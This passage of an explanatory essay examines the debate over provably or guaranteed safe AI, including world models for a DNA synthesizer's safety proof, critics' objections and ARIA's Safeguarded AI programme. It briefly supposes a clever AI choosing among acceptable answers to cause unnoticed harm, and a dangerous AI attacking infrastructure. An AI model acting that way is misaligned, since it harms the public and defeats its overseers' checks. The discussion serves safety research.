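Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two other co-authors of the proposal, had gone further in 2023, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with human-level ability at most tasks) in the title of their paper. They wanted to build "provably compliant systems" from the bottom up, starting with sensors, memory and processors. Each component would have a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and would be guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine the components into larger systems and verify those using the proofs about the parts.

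One example from advocates is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof that the synthesizer has at most some small probability of making one would also meet the 2024 definition. Advocates differ in how much they claim. Ammann argues only that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment. In a comment on her post, Omohundro wrote that any approach to safety that works against powerful AI systems must use formal methods.

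### What would a DNA synthesizer's proof have to model?

Both advocates and critics use DNA synthesizers as an example, because somebody might order a pathogen. A "safe" synthesizer could mean several things, each requiring a different world model.

| Claim | What the world model must describe |
|---|---|
| It makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine's software and hardware, and how someone might tamper with them |
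| It never makes a virus that can infect people | The machine, and how viral proteins interact with human cells |
| It never makes anything that harms people | The machine, and everything its products could do to a person, directly or through other people |

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that verifying that DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. People don't know what much of the body's genetic material does. Andrew Dickson argued in an essay that predicting how harmful a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Nobody can run such a simulation or take the measurements it would have to start from.

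Ammann replied that this would be necessary only for an exact prediction, such as how often a particular patient will cough. She argued that to guarantee a virus can't infect anyone, it's enough to compare each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells. A model of a tiny patch of cell membrane would determine whether any pair lets the virus in. If a virus codes for 10 proteins and there are 3,000 human surface proteins, the test would take 30,000 small simulations, rather than one simulation of trillions of cells. She accepts that it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

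Her argument greatly reduces what has to be modelled, but W(a) ⊆ M(a) is still a strong assumption. The simulations can raise false alarms, but they must never miss an interaction that lets a virus in. Biochemists would have to judge whether anyone can build such a model, and Ammann doesn't claim that anyone has. The argument covers only infection, while the specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also includes toxic substances.

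Omohundro defended only the first claim when he gave the example of a biosafety board's list. That example answers the objection about microbiology, because a world model built around the list contains no biology. But the more ambitious claim that the critics objected to does appear in the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote. The paper gives the example of an AI system that uses a world model of how molecular structures relate to disease to verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set limit.

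Even the claim about a list is partly a claim about a physical machine. Dickson asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or secret backdoors. Ammann suggested using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but agreed that this works only if people can also trust the hardware.

A clever AI system might also choose among acceptable answers in a way that has a harmful effect no one notices. Ammann proposes proving that an answer is the only one that meets the specification, so that the AI system can only give it or withhold it. That choice carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among 1,024 acceptable answers can carry 10 bits. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has answers that can be proved correct and unique. Most DNA design probably doesn't, because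 many different sequences can do the same job.

### Has the problem only moved?

More generally, Hatfield-Dodds objected that the proposal only moves the safety problem, because its advocates now have to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. In the formula above, the verifier checks M(a) ⊆ S, and the difficulty has moved to showing that W(a) ⊆ M(a).

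Making the model vaguer doesn't solve this problem. If M(a) includes every conceivable outcome, W(a) ⊆ M(a) is true, but the verifier can't approve anything because some of those outcomes are harmful. A useful model has to leave out most harmful outcomes without leaving out any that could really happen. In his comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea of finding models that are both sound and useful.

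*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had anticipated the worry that the world is too complicated to model, and gives three replies:

- A world model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI system can be a serious threat only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans. So if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too.
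- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The reply about dangerous AI systems is the weakest, because an attacker only needs a model to find one harmful sequence that works, while a verifier must be right about every sequence it approves, including those an attacker chose because the model is wrong about them. An average error rate on ordinary orders therefore isn't a suitable ε for the formula. The point about explicit assumptions is correct, but it only shows that other approaches have the same difficulty.

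A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI made a more modest claim. He thinks that if researchers prove that each component and each connection between components is correct, any remaining errors must be in the world model or the specification. Software offers good evidence for this, since the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were outside the verified protocols. Narrowing down where errors can be would also help investigators after an accident. But for physical systems, the world model and the specification may contain most of the risk. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software was free of certain faults but not that it would land.

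Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that nobody can verify a large network's weights is less relevant to this proposal. Ammann largely agrees with him, but points out that the proposal's guarantees come from reasoning about a world model, not a large network.

### Physics and design rules

The world models at level 4 start from physics. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that current physical theories are completely accurate in some domains, so a proof based on them would hold as long as the specification also keeps the system within those domains. They acknowledge that the calculations would be immense and suggest reducing them by combining approximate models, as scientists do when they treat a liquid as a collection of molecules.

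A proof doesn't always require a full simulation. Platzer's theorem about the bouncing ball bounds its height for all time without calculating each bounce. But a level 4 model would need a proof that every approximation in it is sound, and engineers often base their approximations on measurements. One of Ammann's own examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to model, and the engineers represented it with three extra springs. The robot played well, but Ammann notes that nobody had certified a limit on the error.

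Omohundro's comment suggests a more practical approach, in which engineers design systems that are simple enough to analyse instead of trying to analyse every possible system. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how their chips behave. The approach is promising for a synthesizer that checks a list, since engineers could keep the machine as simple as possible. Omohundro writes that a software proof is enough if attackers can use only the machine's digital channels. If they can also tamper with the device, engineers need a model of the device and a proof against a class of attackers, which he says is beyond what they commonly do today. Row-hammer attacks have succeeded against ordinary commercial memory chips, so rules that prevent accidental faults don't necessarily stop a deliberate attack.

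### Disagreements about facts and about words

The dispute is partly about what "guarantee" should mean. Dickson holds that no engineered system in the physical world has a guarantee of the kind the proposal promises. Ammann says that useful applications already exist or soon will in aviation, railways and self-driving cars. They can both be right. Engineers can prove that a car will stop if its brakes and sensors perform as assumed. Ammann would count this as a guarantee relative to a model, while Dickson wants one about the world itself.

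Hatfield-Dodds also relies on the stronger meaning when he says that runtime monitoring would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. With a conditional guarantee, monitoring is useful because it can reveal that a condition has failed. But his complaint about the name is reasonable, and some advocates share it. One commenter who works on the approach sees it as providing several imperfect layers of protection, and thinks "guaranteed" doesn't suggest this at all. Ammann writes that the approach doesn't promise "100% safety".

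The proposal's own historical example also fits the weaker meaning. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but theory lowered the failure rate without proving that bridges can't fall.

Other disagreements are about facts, and agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle them:

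- Can anyone build a model of infection that never misses a dangerous virus?
- Will AI systems help people build world models soon enough? Dickson expected them to help with proofs but not nearly as much with models and specifications. Ammann expected AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find counterexamples. AI has since made enormous progress at proving theorems, but Dickson had already conceded that part. Dubray's AI agents did build a detailed model of his restaurant's payment system, but it was wrong about how the payment company's server replies.
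- Can verified tools compete with ordinary AI systems? Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He adds that people can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. Omohundro believes that an AI system limited to formal problems could solve anything people want solved, as long as it returned each solution with a proof. He agrees that controlling agents is a serious problem and wants secure hardware to limit what they can do.

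Hatfield-Dodds was also frustrated that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the risks of general AI systems to argue that it is important. Ammann accepts part of this criticism. She doesn't think the approach can make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open, and she recommends it for problems such as managing electrical grids. She argues that many narrow applications could still protect society by securing the infrastructure that a dangerous AI system might attack, though this protection would not be a guarantee about the dangerous system itself.

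### ARIA's programme

Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old, and pointed to projects funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as future tests. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis for ARIA's programme, had the subtitle "constructing guaranteed safety".

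The programme has since changed direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes the original aim as showing that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann says the programme changed because AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

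The faster progress led ARIA to cancel the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI models. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that he would probably have funded none of the applicants, because he expected many of the abilities the programme needed to appear soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann succeeded him as director.

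The programme now aims to make formal modelling and verification much faster and more widely applicable. It is funding an open-source toolkit that many AI agents would use to write models and proofs, while people focus on checking the specifications and assumptions. ARIA wants to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, rather than seek agreement on gatekeepers. It hopes to move on to physical systems such as power grids and medical devices. Ammann describes a design for these systems that is like Simplex, with a certificate that the whole system meets its specification.

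Her plans for scientific models, such as models of epidemics, are more cautious. She writes that these may require checking whether a model is consistent rather than correct. A consistent model of infection wouldn't be enough for the synthesizer, because it could still be wrong about which viruses infect people. She also lists as an open challenge the problem Dickson had raised of how someone who didn't produce a proof can know that it is about the system in question.

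The revised thesis doesn't name a completed demonstration by the programme on a physical system. Its evidence that verified software can withstand attack comes from HACMS, an earlier American military research programme. Professional attackers tested systems, including a helicopter that carries people, that contained verified components such as seL4, and those components withstood the attacks. As of May 2026, ARIA had committed all of the programme's funding for tools but not all of its funding for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

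Success in cybersecurity wouldn't settle the dispute about physical systems, because Hatfield-Dodds already supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. A verified synthesizer that resisted attempts to make it print unlisted sequences would be better evidence for Omohundro's claim. Evidence for Ammann's claim about infection would have to come from experiments testing whether her kind of model ever misses a virus.
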